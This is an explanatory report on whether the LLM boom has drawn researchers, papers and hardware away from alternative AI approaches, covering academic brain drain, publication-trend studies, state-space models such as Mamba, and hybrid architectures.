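Offers have since gone far higher. In *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, a commentary in Nature, Sanders and Schneier (2026) cite a report that Meta offered one researcher $250 million over four years. That is $62.5 million a year, over 100 times what the best-paid academics earn. Sternlicht (2025) reported in *AI companies are throwing big money at newly minted PhDs* that new PhDs can get high six-figure and sometimes seven-figure salaries.

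Few people get offers like Meta's $250 million. Before the boom, academics who moved to industry ended up earning 63% more than those who moved to another university, a large difference but much closer to what is typical.

*Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"*, the Nature commentary available in full on Schneier on Security, cites a finding that highly cited researchers about five years into their careers were 100 times as likely to move to industry in the following year as ten-year veterans with average citations. This compares two extremes, so it doesn't show that universities are emptying, but it fits the prediction that a field loses its young people first. Sanders and Schneier want universities to stop bidding for stars, raise pay for graduate students and postdocs, and compete on intellectual freedom.

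Some evidence suggests that researchers value the freedom to publish, since companies that allow it can hire them for about 20% less than companies that don't. Access to computing power matters too. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in an interview relayed by 张 in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* that it would be very hard to give up industry's resources and go back to working with poorly equipped graduate students. A lab that builds world models can offer plenty of chips and perhaps the right to publish, while a university group working on spiking networks can offer only the right to publish.

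### What students lose

When professors leave a university, the loss may include the students they would have taught. Gofman and Jin (2022) tried to measure this in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*. They found 211 AI professors who left North American universities, fully or partly, between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 149 took jobs in industry and 62 founded start-ups. They then looked at 504 graduates who had founded AI companies, and compared universities that had lost many professors with those that had lost few.

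The study measured departures of tenured professors four to six years before a student graduated, usually before the student arrived. When departures were one standard deviation higher, nearly 5% fewer graduates founded AI companies, and those who did raised 20% less early funding, a drop of $1.66 million. Departures one to three years before graduation had no clear effect, presumably because those students had already received some teaching. The effect was stronger for professors of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers.

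Gofman and Jin tested several other explanations. Most of the founders (87%) set up in a different city from their university, so changes in the local economy are an unlikely cause. Graduates founded just as many software companies outside AI, which counts against a general decline at the university. The affected universities also attracted as many winners of prestigious AI fellowships as before, so good students don't seem to have gone elsewhere. Lost knowledge is the most convincing explanation left, although universities didn't lose professors at random.

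A 5% drop is modest, but the drop could be larger for an approach that only a few professors teach. If one of them left, students at most of their universities would have nobody else to learn it from. The study can't test this because it counts all AI start-ups together.

Many professors now keep their university posts while they work for AI companies. Simon Business School's *AI Brain Drain* describes follow-up research in which professors who combined university and industry work did more harm than those who left completely, partly because they were distracted from teaching. This finding may not apply to professors on full leave. Gonzalez expects most of his colleagues on leave to stay in industry. If they do, their universities will have kept posts open for people who never return.

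### Drawn toward LLMs

The clearest evidence that LLMs draw people from other kinds of AI comes from Google. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize in 2024. According to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, Google has reassigned most of the original authors over the past year, and nearly a quarter of the full-time core authors have left the company. Some of those who stayed moved to research agents based on Gemini, Google's LLM. John Jumper, who shared the prize, spent time on a team that improves AI coding, then left for Anthropic.

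Google replied that its science team had widened its work without changing direction. That may be partly true, since other AlphaFold authors went to enzyme design, genomics and nuclear fusion. AlphaFold was also never meant as a route to AGI. Still, if a company will move a Nobel laureate to LLM coding, less celebrated projects probably have little protection from similar moves.

Universities have lost people in the same way. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California, who worked on reinforcement learning for small open models, went on leave to Google DeepMind in March. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta in July. In a rough count relayed by 爱范儿, The Atlantic found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies.

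Many of these people would never have worked on alternatives to LLMs. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, a reprint from The Washington Post, reports that the economists Chad Jones and Anton Korinek have joined Anthropic and that a third, Alexander Imas, has joined Google. Jones is on leave from Stanford's business school, whose dean told Business Insider that she worries about losing faculty to AI companies (The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026)). These moves may hurt economics, but they don't take researchers away from program search. Recruits from mathematics and physics may even leave more researchers for other kinds of AI, by filling jobs that AI researchers would otherwise have taken.

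Immigration used to relieve some of that pressure in the United States. The number of AI researchers and developers moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the last year, according to Stanford HAI. With fewer newcomers, an American lab that wants to expand has to hire more of its staff from other American employers.

### Drawn away from LLMs

Yann LeCun, David Silver and Richard Sutton, the usual examples of researchers leaving LLMs for other approaches, were already pursuing those approaches before they changed jobs. LeCun favored world models at Meta, and Silver worked on reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind. Sutton left one start-up to found another, in pursuit of what he called "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence", according to Constantin. The founders of Emulate had also worked on world models at DeepMind. These moves may have saved the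 work from neglect, but they didn't by themselves add researchers to it.

Louis Castricato, a Brown University student, left LLMs for world models. His company, Overworld, is tiny and makes video game worlds, according to an Associated Press story that ABC News republished. Other students may share his view that fundamental research on LLMs is over, but nobody seems to have counted how many have changed fields.

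New labels can also make the movement look larger than it is, because a roboticist who starts calling a project a world model hasn't changed fields. Martin Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, has worked on robotics for more than four decades. He told the Associated Press that "physical AI", the current name for much of this work, is a development of what people used to call robotics.

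The new labs can afford to hire, so the few famous departures could still become a steady flow. The five labs in the funding table raised about $3.55 billion in 2026. If they spend half of it on staff over three years, at $1 million per person per year, they can employ about 590 people. That is more than the 442 new AI PhDs whom companies, universities and government hired in the United States and Canada in 2024. Each engineer hired from OpenAI would add to the number of people working on alternatives, but a reinforcement-learning researcher hired from DeepMind would already be one of them.

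Most of the moves reporters describe are between LLM companies. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) says departures interrupt projects and leave companies paying repeatedly for the same small group of people. The Next Web adds that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reportedly worries that new staff come for the money. People who choose jobs for the money are unlikely to leave for a less popular approach unless its backers can match their pay.

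### What nobody has counted

No dataset yet estimates how many people would be working on alternatives without the boom. There isn't even a good count of how many work on them now, because studies of researchers' careers sort people in other ways. Akcigit and colleagues separate researchers at universities from those at companies. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) sorts computer scientists by whether they publish mostly in AI, systems or theory each year, and records a move when their main field changes. Someone who switched from spiking networks to LLMs would count as an AI researcher throughout.

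Conference records don't settle whether the boom has drawn researchers away from other approaches. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) tracked 4,181 authors in natural language processing, the field that LLMs came from. After 2020, they published a smaller share of their work at the field's own conferences and more at general machine-learning ones. They may have broadened their interests, or the general conferences may have filled up with LLM research.

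A better study would start with everyone who published on alternatives such as world models or program search between 2018 and 2021, then record what each works on now and who has joined since. That would show whether alternatives are losing people on balance. To find out what the boom caused, researchers would also need a similar group that the boom hadn't affected, which is hard to think of because LLM companies recruit even economists. Students who would have chosen program search in 2023 but went straight into LLMs would be especially hard to find, because they never published on anything else.

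### Secrecy

François Chollet also blamed OpenAI for the end of open publication at the leading labs, and he is right that these labs have become less open. Google published the transformer in 2017 for anyone to use. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training methods, citing competition as one reason. Google and Anthropic have also stopped disclosing such details for several of their largest systems, according to United Nations University. Fudan University reports that the average score on an index of how much AI developers reveal about their models fell from 58 to 40.

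But companies restricted publication before the LLM boom too. Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018 with others who moved between universities. Three years later, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers a year than they would have otherwise, and their patents had risen more than sixfold. Some of the openness that Chollet misses would therefore have disappeared even without ChatGPT, as researchers changed employers.

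Secrecy about LLMs mainly hurts people who want to build something similar. A diffusion-model team would benefit much more than a program-search team from knowing how OpenAI prepares its training data. Leaving failures unpublished may hurt a wider range of researchers. If Google has tried an unusual design on a large scale and found that it doesn't work, outsiders could spend years finding out the same thing.

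Open-weight models make up for part of this. They let anyone study and modify a working LLM, and their developers often describe the design. This openness allowed Tan and colleagues to compare 58 LLM designs and trace the spread of recurrent layers. Meta released a new family of open models this year (Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*). Many of the best open models are Chinese, and Quartz reports that China leads the world in AI publications and citations. China accounted for 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, according to United Nations University.

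Open weights are still less useful than open research because they don't include the training data or the failed experiments, and a company can stop releasing them at any time. Apertus, a Swiss LLM from two public universities and a national computing center, is more open because its developers published the data and the whole process. But university projects like this need people who stay. Ruff (2026) points out in *From Campus to Community Part Two* that the Berkeley labs behind Spark and Ray, two widely used programs for large-scale computing, planned five years ahead, and that departures now make such long-term planning harder. One of Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model, before Koyejo left for Meta.

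Chollet is therefore right about the leading American labs, but he overstates how much everyone else has lost. Engineers also take knowledge of what worked at one company to the next. Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that it tried to get confidential information from Apple employees during recruitment. A well-funded world-model lab can hire people who know what worked elsewhere, while a university group usually has to wait for someone to publish it.

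## Have research papers narrowed to language models?

Researchers' papers are more direct evidence of what they work on than employment records are. Several teams have sorted large collections of papers by topic, and all of them find rapid growth in work on language models. It is less clear whether AI research as a whole has narrowed, and the best evidence of narrowing starts years before ChatGPT.

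### Before the LLM boom

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) downloaded 1.84 million papers, dating up to August 2020, from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, often before peer review. To find the papers about AI, they started with about 89,000 that authors had filed under four AI categories, identified terms that were unusually common in them, and added papers from other categories that used those terms heavily. A program sorted words from the abstracts into 750 topics based on which words tended to appear together, and the researchers discarded 193 that were too common or too hard to interpret.

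Klinger and colleagues then measured how diverse the papers were in three ways. Two of the measures roughly capture the chance that two papers drawn at random are about different topics. If AI research consisted of two unrelated topics with half the papers each, that chance would be 50%. If the split were 90 to 10, it would be 18%. One of these two measures also gives more weight to topics that rarely appear in the same paper. The third measure adds up the distances between topics and ignores how many papers each topic has, so it would score both splits the same.

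By the first two measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012, as researchers applied deep learning to more problems, then stopped rising around 2017. The pattern held with another way of identifying AI papers, another program for finding topics, and a sample with the same number of papers from each year. Some of these versions showed a slight decline at the end, but stagnation describes the results better than narrowing.

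The mix of methods changed more clearly than the overall diversity did. Topics typical of symbolic AI lost share, as did some statistical methods. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, similarly reported that deep learning's share of AI papers quadrupled after 2012 while the share using statistical methods halved.

Klinger and colleagues also compared companies with universities by repeatedly drawing 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without, all from after 2015. The company papers were less diverse by every measure. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems and computing hardware, and did less work on symbolic methods, evolutionary computing, health and the ethics of AI. But they were more likely than universities to work on reinforcement learning, so a narrower range of research didn't necessarily exclude alternatives to language models.

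A second comparison, of 188 organizations that had published at least 75 AI papers, gave weaker results. Companies usually came out as less diverse, but many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Some famous universities, including Stanford and MIT, were among the least diverse organizations.

Companies accounted for only about 10% of participation in AI papers, but their papers received about twice as many citations as others, even after adjusting for topic. Klinger and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that companies may have drawn universities toward their own interests through citations and joint projects. Companies may instead have chosen to work with universities that already shared those interests.

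### Did the narrowing continue?

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the question to 2025 in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*. For each year, they drew random pairs of papers and measured the distance between their technical vocabularies, from 0 (the same terms in the same proportions) to 1 (no terms in common). Among about 440,000 computer science papers on arXiv, the average distance fell at a nearly constant rate from 2015. It barely changed in mathematics and physics.

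The decline looks tiny, about 0.0019 a year up to 2022 and 0.0011 a year afterward, because two random papers share few technical terms to begin with. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute it to computer scientists converging on deep learning and generative AI. Paper length can't be the main reason, although longer papers tend to overlap more, because papers in mathematics and physics were lengthening faster through 2022.

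A more serious problem is that the study covers all of computer science. Suppose AI's share of computer science papers rose from 30% to 60%. The chance that two random papers were both about AI would rise from 9% to 36%, and the average distance between papers would fall even if AI research were as varied as ever. The decline may therefore reflect AI's growing share of computer science more than a narrowing of AI research. The decline also slowed slightly after ChatGPT appeared, which weakens the case that the LLM boom caused it.

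Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Paper Espresso* that AI research is broadening. They used an LLM to label by topic 13,388 papers that users of the AI platform Hugging Face had recommended between May 2023 and April 2026. The entropy of the labels, which measures how evenly papers are spread across topics, stayed around 7.9 bits, about what 240 equally common topics would give.

The level score is weak evidence of variety. The LLM chose its labels freely, so "VLMs" and "vision-language models" counted as two topics. Once Du and colleagues merged such labels, five topics covered 56% of the papers, and three of the five were types of language model or models that combine language with images. The feed also grew from 259 papers a month to a peak of 923. A larger sample should contain more rare labels, so the score could stay level even if research narrowed somewhat. And because the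 data begin after ChatGPT's release, they can't show what changed when it arrived.

### Language models at five conferences

AI researchers publish much of their most important work at conferences, which select papers by peer review. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) analyzed 80,814 papers from the main programs of five conferences between 2017 and 2025. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR cover machine learning in general, ACL covers language processing, and CVPR covers computer vision. For each paper, a program picked the most representative phrases from the title and, where available, the authors' keywords. Khanbayov and Kurban then merged different spellings and synonyms.

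Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword containing "language model". The number rose to 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025. The conferences were growing too, so the table also gives each topic's share of that year's papers.

| Topic | Earlier count | Share then | Count in 2025 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Under 340 (2022) | Under 3.9% | 3,720 | 18.8% |
| Diffusion models | 128 (2022) | 1.5% | 2,101 | 10.6% |
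| Reinforcement learning | 138 (2017) | 5.6% | 1,202 | 6.1% |
| State-space models | 3 (2023) | 0.02% | 42 | 0.2% |
| World models | 4 (2023) | 0.03% | 40 | 0.2% |

The first three rows cover families of related keywords, while the last two count a single label each. The single label "large language models" had 1,296 papers in 2025, and "reinforcement learning" had 595. The diffusion row is weak evidence about alternatives to LLMs, because researchers use diffusion mainly to generate images and video. Diffusion language models make up a small part of that row.

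State-space models and world models each grew about fourfold between 2024 and 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban list both among the topics most likely to surge next, but their method has a modest record. Of the 71 topics it would have flagged in 2022, only 19 (27%) had at least tripled their number of papers by 2025, compared with 13.5% of all topics tested. Tripling isn't a very demanding standard, since the conferences more than doubled in size over those years.

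*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader set of papers, with 168,331 from 77 computer science conferences between 2019 and 2024. The researchers used a small Llama model to classify each paper as related to LLMs or not, based on its title and abstract. The model classified 503 papers as LLM-related in 2019, 2,027 in 2022 and 7,109 in 2024. The researchers don't report how often it was right.

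The number of LLM papers grew by about 59% a year before 2022 and 87% a year afterward, so the boom sped up a trend that was already strong. Xia and colleagues count early language models such as Google's BERT, which authors didn't always describe as language models in their titles, so some of the jump that Khanbayov and Kurban found may come from a change in vocabulary.

The concentration also varies widely by field. By 2024, more than 60% of papers at the main language-processing conferences were related to LLMs, compared with around 20% at machine-learning conferences and roughly 10% in computer vision. Theoretical computer science had the fewest. A researcher who attends ACL, a language-processing conference, could reasonably feel that LLMs have taken over, even though most papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, are still about other topics.

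Part of the growth at machine-learning conferences comes from researchers who changed conferences without changing subject. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* found that established language researchers published about 4% of their papers at general machine-learning conferences in 2015 and 31% in 2025. It attributes the rise more to their choice of conference than to new research topics. It also estimates that a language paper receives 75 to 118% more citations at a general conference than at a language one, which gives researchers a good reason to move. Moving a paper from ACL to NeurIPS doesn't change the five-conference total, which includes both, but moving one from a language conference outside the five makes LLM research appear to grow.

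### Whose reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning appears to have held its own. Its share of papers rose slightly between 2017 and 2025, and it was still the most common topic at ICLR and NeurIPS over the whole period. In 2025 there was about one paper on reinforcement learning for every three on language models. The funding gap was much wider, with the five alternative labs raising about one dollar in 2026 for every hundred that went to OpenAI and Anthropic.

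But a paper on using reinforcement learning to train LLMs is part of the LLM boom. Khanbayov and Kurban note that reinforcement learning grew faster in 2024 and 2025, just as LLM research peaked, and suspect a connection. Du and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In mid-2024, about a quarter of the reinforcement-learning papers in their sample mentioned learning from human feedback, the technique that helped turn base models into chatbots. By early 2025, about 65% mentioned GRPO, a method developers use mainly to train LLMs to reason.

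Reinforcement learning needed about 1,118 papers in 2025 to match its 2017 share of 5.6%, and it had only 84 more than that. If more than 7% of its 2025 papers were about training LLMs, as is almost certainly the case, the share left for other reinforcement learning research (robots, games, agents that learn from scratch) has fallen since 2017.

A fall in the number of such papers is much less likely. The number would be below the 2017 count of 138 only if more than 88% of the 2025 papers were about LLMs. If the 65% figure applied to all five conferences, about 420 papers would remain after excluding those about LLMs. That is three times as many as in 2017, but only 2.1% of the total. The true number is probably higher, because people who recommend papers on Hugging Face are especially interested in LLMs.

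Papers about training LLMs may still help other uses of reinforcement learning. A more stable training algorithm or a better way to assign credit for a long sequence of actions could help someone building a robot. But most of the new methods start from a model that has already learned a great deal from text, so they don't help much with the kind of learning from experience that interests Sutton and Silver.

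### What declined

Older language-processing tasks have most clearly lost ground. Papers on machine translation at ACL peaked at 64 in 2019 and have been roughly flat since 2022. In the three years from 2022, the conference grew from 1,651 papers to 4,547, and papers labeled "large language models" went from 5 to 447. Work on coreference (deciding which words refer to the same person or thing), discourse parsing, grammar correction and word meanings has leveled off or declined in absolute numbers, according to Khanbayov and Kurban.

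LLMs can do many of these tasks without a purpose-built system, so researchers have less reason to write a paper about one. Some of the work has also continued under another name, since a paper on translating with an LLM may carry only the LLM label. The decline reduces the variety of problems that language researchers study, and probably the variety of methods too. But few people ever regarded grammar correction as a rival route to AGI, so the decline is weak evidence about what is happening to world models or program search.

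At broader conferences, older subjects have mostly kept growing, but more slowly than the total number of papers. Khanbayov and Kurban describe NeurIPS as the clearest counterexample to the idea that LLMs have replaced everything else, because established areas such as optimization and graph neural networks still produce many papers there.

*How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. It groups 32,559 papers on language, vision and machine learning into topics, then compares the number in each topic in 2022–2024 with the number in 2019–2021. The five topics that shrank most were all in machine learning. Classical inference fell to 51% of its earlier level, the theory of fairness to 58%, and offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded experience, to 65%. The other two, training very deep networks and learning from graphs,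 shrank less. The topics that more than doubled included LLMs and image generation with diffusion models.

Muntakim and colleagues describe these as declines in absolute numbers, but they aimed to include only about 1,500 papers per field per year. Their machine-learning papers all come from NeurIPS, which by Khanbayov and Kurban's count published 5,660 papers in the first period and 9,940 in the second. If the samples from the two periods were about the same size, a topic whose count in the sample fell to 0.57 times its earlier level would have kept the same actual number of papers. Offline reinforcement learning would then have grown by about 14%, and only classical inference, of the five topics, would have shrunk. Khanbayov and Kurban also found that offline reinforcement learning grew after 2022, to 1.6 times its earlier level, but more slowly than the conferences as a whole. Both studies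 therefore suggest that offline reinforcement learning's share of papers fell while the total number of papers grew.

Some of these topics also declined for reasons unrelated to LLMs. For instance, engineers largely worked out how to train very deep networks, so there was less left to publish.

Muntakim and colleagues also give a rough indication of how much ideas spread between fields. In 2022–2024, language papers cited vision papers at only 6% of the rate expected if authors cited papers without regard to field, and vision papers cited language papers at 11%. These figures should be higher if the boom's ideas were spreading widely. But computer vision does use language models (CVPR had about 70 papers labeled "vision-language models" in 2025, up from almost none in 2020), and people often use shared software without citing the paper behind it.

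### What paper counts leave out

Much of the research at the largest companies never becomes a paper. Xia and colleagues found that Google ranked first or second in the number of LLM papers from 2019 to 2023, but that universities such as Tsinghua in Beijing had taken the lead by 2024. Universities have become more active, but companies have also become more secretive, so paper counts increasingly measure what academics choose to study and probably underestimate work on LLMs. They may underestimate work on alternatives too, since a start-up with a billion dollars and a new kind of world model has commercial reasons not to publish.

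New labels can inflate paper counts and exaggerate moves between fields. "World model" first appears as a keyword in Khanbayov and Kurban's data in 2023, but David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber presented a well-known paper with "world models" in its title at NeurIPS in 2018. Earlier work on the idea was often called model-based reinforcement learning. Some of the tenfold growth since 2023 must therefore come from authors adopting a fashionable term. The same happens with LLMs when someone who has spent years making neural networks run faster tests the latest method on a language model and puts "LLM" in the title.

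A paper count, like a head count, doesn't measure differences in resources. The large diffusion study by Wang and colleagues counts as one paper, and so does a short theoretical argument that needed no computer. Researchers working on program search could publish steadily without ever getting the computing power to test their ideas at scale.

The effort behind a typical paper may also be changing. Bekkerman and colleagues found that the yearly number of computer science papers from Asia grew by about 1,030 a year up to 2022 and by about 4,540 a year afterward, and they link the acceleration to researchers' use of LLMs. If these tools let the same person write twice as many papers, the number of papers on state-space models could double without anyone new taking up the subject.

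### Which sense of crowding out fits?

The counts don't show a decline in work on other approaches. At the five conferences, the number of papers without a language-model keyword rose from about 8,400 in 2022 to 16,080 in 2025. Work on reinforcement learning probably grew even excluding the part related to LLMs, and work on state-space models and world models grew from almost nothing. Program search and spiking networks could be exceptions, but the studies that extend past 2022 report no separate figures for them.

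The evidence is much stronger for the second claim, that other approaches have a smaller share. Papers without a language-model keyword fell from at least 96% of the total to 81% in three years, and reinforcement learning for purposes other than LLMs almost certainly also lost share. Symbolic AI was already losing share before 2020, so the LLM boom can't have started that decline, though it may have prolonged it.

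Whether the boom reduced the number of papers on other subjects depends on how fast the conferences would have grown without it. They grew by about 29% a year from 2017 to 2022 and about 31% a year from 2022 to 2025, so the boom hardly changed the rate. If they had kept growing at the earlier rate and language models had kept their 2022 share of papers, there would have been about 18,000 papers on other subjects in 2025. The actual number was 11% lower. But deep learning drove much of the earlier growth, which might have slowed without a new success to attract students and money. If growth without the boom had been below about 24% a year, the boom would have increased the number of papers on other subjects. The calculation is also only a rough guide to how much research there is on alternatives to LLMs, because most of the other papers are about subjects like image generation, medical applications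 and the theory of machine learning.

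## Do chips built for transformers help or hinder other designs?

Researchers can write a paper about an alternative to LLMs using very little computing power, but they have to train it at large scale to show that it can compete with LLMs. Nearly all the chips available for such training are tuned for neural networks like LLMs. These chips help more when the alternative's arithmetic closely resembles a transformer's.

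### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are better. Hooker's main example is the long delay before neural networks succeeded. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but they ran them on ordinary processors (CPUs), which fetch data through a narrow channel and carry out instructions largely one after another. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four graphics chips (GPUs).

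Hardware once favored symbolic AI. Several of the special-purpose AI computers of the 1980s suited its languages, such as Lisp and Prolog, but were a poor match for neural networks.

Hooker expected the problem to get worse as chips became more specialized. By her figures, a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and only makes commercial sense if it will be used for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore design for models that already have customers. She gives the example of capsule networks, a computer-vision design meant to cope better with rotated objects. They ran reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

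Capsule networks might have failed on any chip. Hooker admits that it's hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

### Why some arithmetic is so much faster

AI chips can calculate much faster than they can fetch numbers from memory, so they work best when they use each number many times. To multiply two matrices (grids of numbers) with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a chip fetches two million numbers and performs about two billion operations, or 1,000 per number. To add the same matrices, it fetches the same two million numbers but performs only one million operations, so it spends most of its time waiting for data.

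Chip makers have increased this difference by adding circuits that only multiply matrices. Nvidia's A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second with these circuits and 19 trillion with its ordinary ones, according to the blog post *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part III*. For the newer H100, the figures are 989 trillion and 67 trillion. The matrix circuits are about 15 or 16 times as fast on both chips, partly because they use less precise numbers.

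Transformers mostly perform large matrix multiplications, and in training they process every position in a text at once. A method that must finish one step before starting the next can't use the chip as fully.

### State-space models as a test case

State-space models should have a large advantage on long texts because they replace attention's comparisons between tokens with a running summary. Dao and Gu (2024) estimate in *Transformers are SSMs* that training an attention layer takes about T²N operations, where T is the number of tokens and N is the length of the lists of numbers that the layer compares. A state-space layer takes about TN², where N is the size of its summary. If N is 128 in both cases, attention needs 16 times as many operations for a text of 2,048 tokens, and 1,024 times as many for one of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a novel.

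But if the state-space layer can't use the A100's matrix circuits, its operations run about 16 times more slowly, which would erase its whole theoretical advantage at 2,048 tokens.

Early state-space models avoided the problem because their rules for updating the summary never changed. A token therefore always had the same influence on the output a given number of steps later, so a program could calculate these influences once and apply them to the whole text in parallel. But such a model can't give a word more or less influence depending on what the word is. Gu and Dao (2023) tested this in *Mamba* with a task in which the model had to repeat certain tokens and ignore filler that appeared at random intervals. A network with fixed rules got 18.3% right, and one whose rules depended on the current token got 97.0%.

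Mamba therefore used rules that depend on the input, so it couldn't use the shortcut. Gu and Dao had to write special GPU code instead, relying partly on a method called a parallel scan. Suppose each step multiplies the summary h by a and adds b. Two steps in a row turn h into a₂(a₁h + b₁) + b₂, which equals (a₂a₁)h + (a₂b₁ + b₂). That is again one multiplication and one addition, so the chip can merge steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. Instead of 1,024 steps in a row, the chip needs ten rounds of merging and about ten more to recover the intermediate results.

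The other main trick was to keep the summaries in the chip's small, fast memory instead of writing each one to its large, slow memory. The survey *Technologies on Effectiveness and Efficiency* (2025) reports that this made the calculation 20 to 40 times as fast in practice.

Even so, a scan doesn't use the matrix circuits, and this limited Mamba to a small summary, typically with N = 16. Dao and Gu solved the problem in Mamba-2 by simplifying the model. All the numbers in one part of the summary now fade at the same rate, which makes the model slightly less expressive but lets a program do most of the calculation by matrix multiplication. The program cuts the text into chunks, handles each chunk much as attention would, and passes a summary from one chunk to the next. With chunks of 64 tokens, a text of 8,192 tokens needs about 524,000 comparisons instead of the 67 million in full attention,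 and a scan of 128 steps instead of 8,192.

The new code ran two to eight times as fast as Mamba's and allowed a summary at least eight times as large. It was as fast as the best attention code at about 2,000 tokens and six times as fast at 16,000, where the number of operations alone would suggest more than 100 times. That number leaves out constant factors and the time spent moving data, and engineers had also spent years tuning attention code.

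Chips built for transformers thus changed the design of Mamba-2, a rival to transformers, with some drawbacks. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mamba-2 gave up some expressive power for faster training and performs worse than the first Mamba when both generate text at the same speed. Mamba-2 also can't reliably tell whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Mamba-3 fixes this by letting each token rotate the model's running summary of the text as well as fade it. If each 1 turns the summary halfway around, an even number of ones returns it to where it started.

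Mamba-3 also uses circuits that would otherwise sit idle. When Mamba-2 generates text, the chip spends most of its time reading and writing the summary. Lahoti and colleagues found that the chip could do up to four times as much arithmetic per update without noticeably slowing generation. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model was 2.2 percentage points more accurate than a transformer on a set of language tasks.

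For state-space models, the hardware lottery was a handicap that a few researchers could overcome. Mamba-2 appeared about six months after Mamba, and its developers could borrow from transformers. GoombaLab's *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part IV* notes that researchers and large companies had worked for seven years to make transformers run efficiently, and explains how to apply many of the same techniques to Mamba-2. One example is splitting a layer across several chips. With Mamba, the chips had to pool their results twice per layer, compared with once for a transformer. Mamba-2 removed the extra exchange.

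### Which large models are hybrids?

The largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, released in February 2026, has 45 recurrent layers and 15 attention layers, according to Raschka's *hybrid attention*. The recurrent layers use Gated DeltaNet, which can overwrite particular items in its summary. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear has 20 recurrent layers and seven attention layers. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash is also a hybrid, as is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* describes as a preview of Qwen4's design. In *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, Lambert (2026) wrote that developers everywhere seemed to be adopting hybrids at once.

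Nvidia has published the most detailed comparisons. Its Nemotron 3 models consist mainly of Mamba-2 layers and mixture-of-experts layers. Each mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks but uses only a few for each token. The models have just a few attention layers, which let them look up exact details, according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). The table is based on *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), a study by the nonprofit institute Ai2.

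| Hybrid | Total parameters | Attention-only model | Result for the hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 billion | Qwen3-30B-A3B | More accurate on most academic benchmarks, before fine-tuning |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | GPT-OSS-120B | Up to 2.2 times the output, higher accuracy |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | GLM-5.1 | 5.9 times the output, similar accuracy |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 times the output, similar accuracy |
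| Olmo Hybrid | 7 billion | Olmo 3 | Learns more from the same training, better on long texts |

Output here means the amount of text a given set of chips can generate in a given time. Most of the hybrid's advantage comes from memory. An attention layer in Nemotron 3 Ultra stores 512 numbers for each token it has read, while a Mamba-2 layer stores about 2.1 million numbers however long the text is. The attention layer needs less memory up to 4,096 tokens, but at a million tokens it needs about 244 times as much. Agents that work on one task for hours produce long texts, so demand for such agents favors hybrids.

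Nvidia's figures for Ultra probably exaggerate what the hybrid design contributes. The company chose a test with long outputs, where hybrids do best, and ran its own model on its own software and the others on a different program. Ultra was only 1.6 times as fast as Qwen3.5, which is also a hybrid. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) later reported that an Nvidia hybrid generated 2.34 times as much text as a Qwen3.5 model of about the same size. If two hybrids can differ by that much, some of Ultra's lead over attention-only models must come from something other than the hybrid design. But Ultra uses 55 billion parameters for each token, more than GLM-5.1 or Kimi K2.6, which should have made it slower.

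Olmo Hybrid is better evidence because Ai2 built both models in the comparison and ran controlled experiments at several sizes. The hybrid learned more efficiently, though Ai2 trained the two models slightly differently on long texts. At first it generated text more slowly than Olmo 3, but programmers closed much of the gap by improving vLLM, a free program for running LLMs. The newsletter Interconnects similarly warned that Qwen3.5's hybrid design could strain some open-source tools. Software written for transformers can therefore hold back a rival design after the chip problem has been solved, but usually not for long if the rival has enough users.

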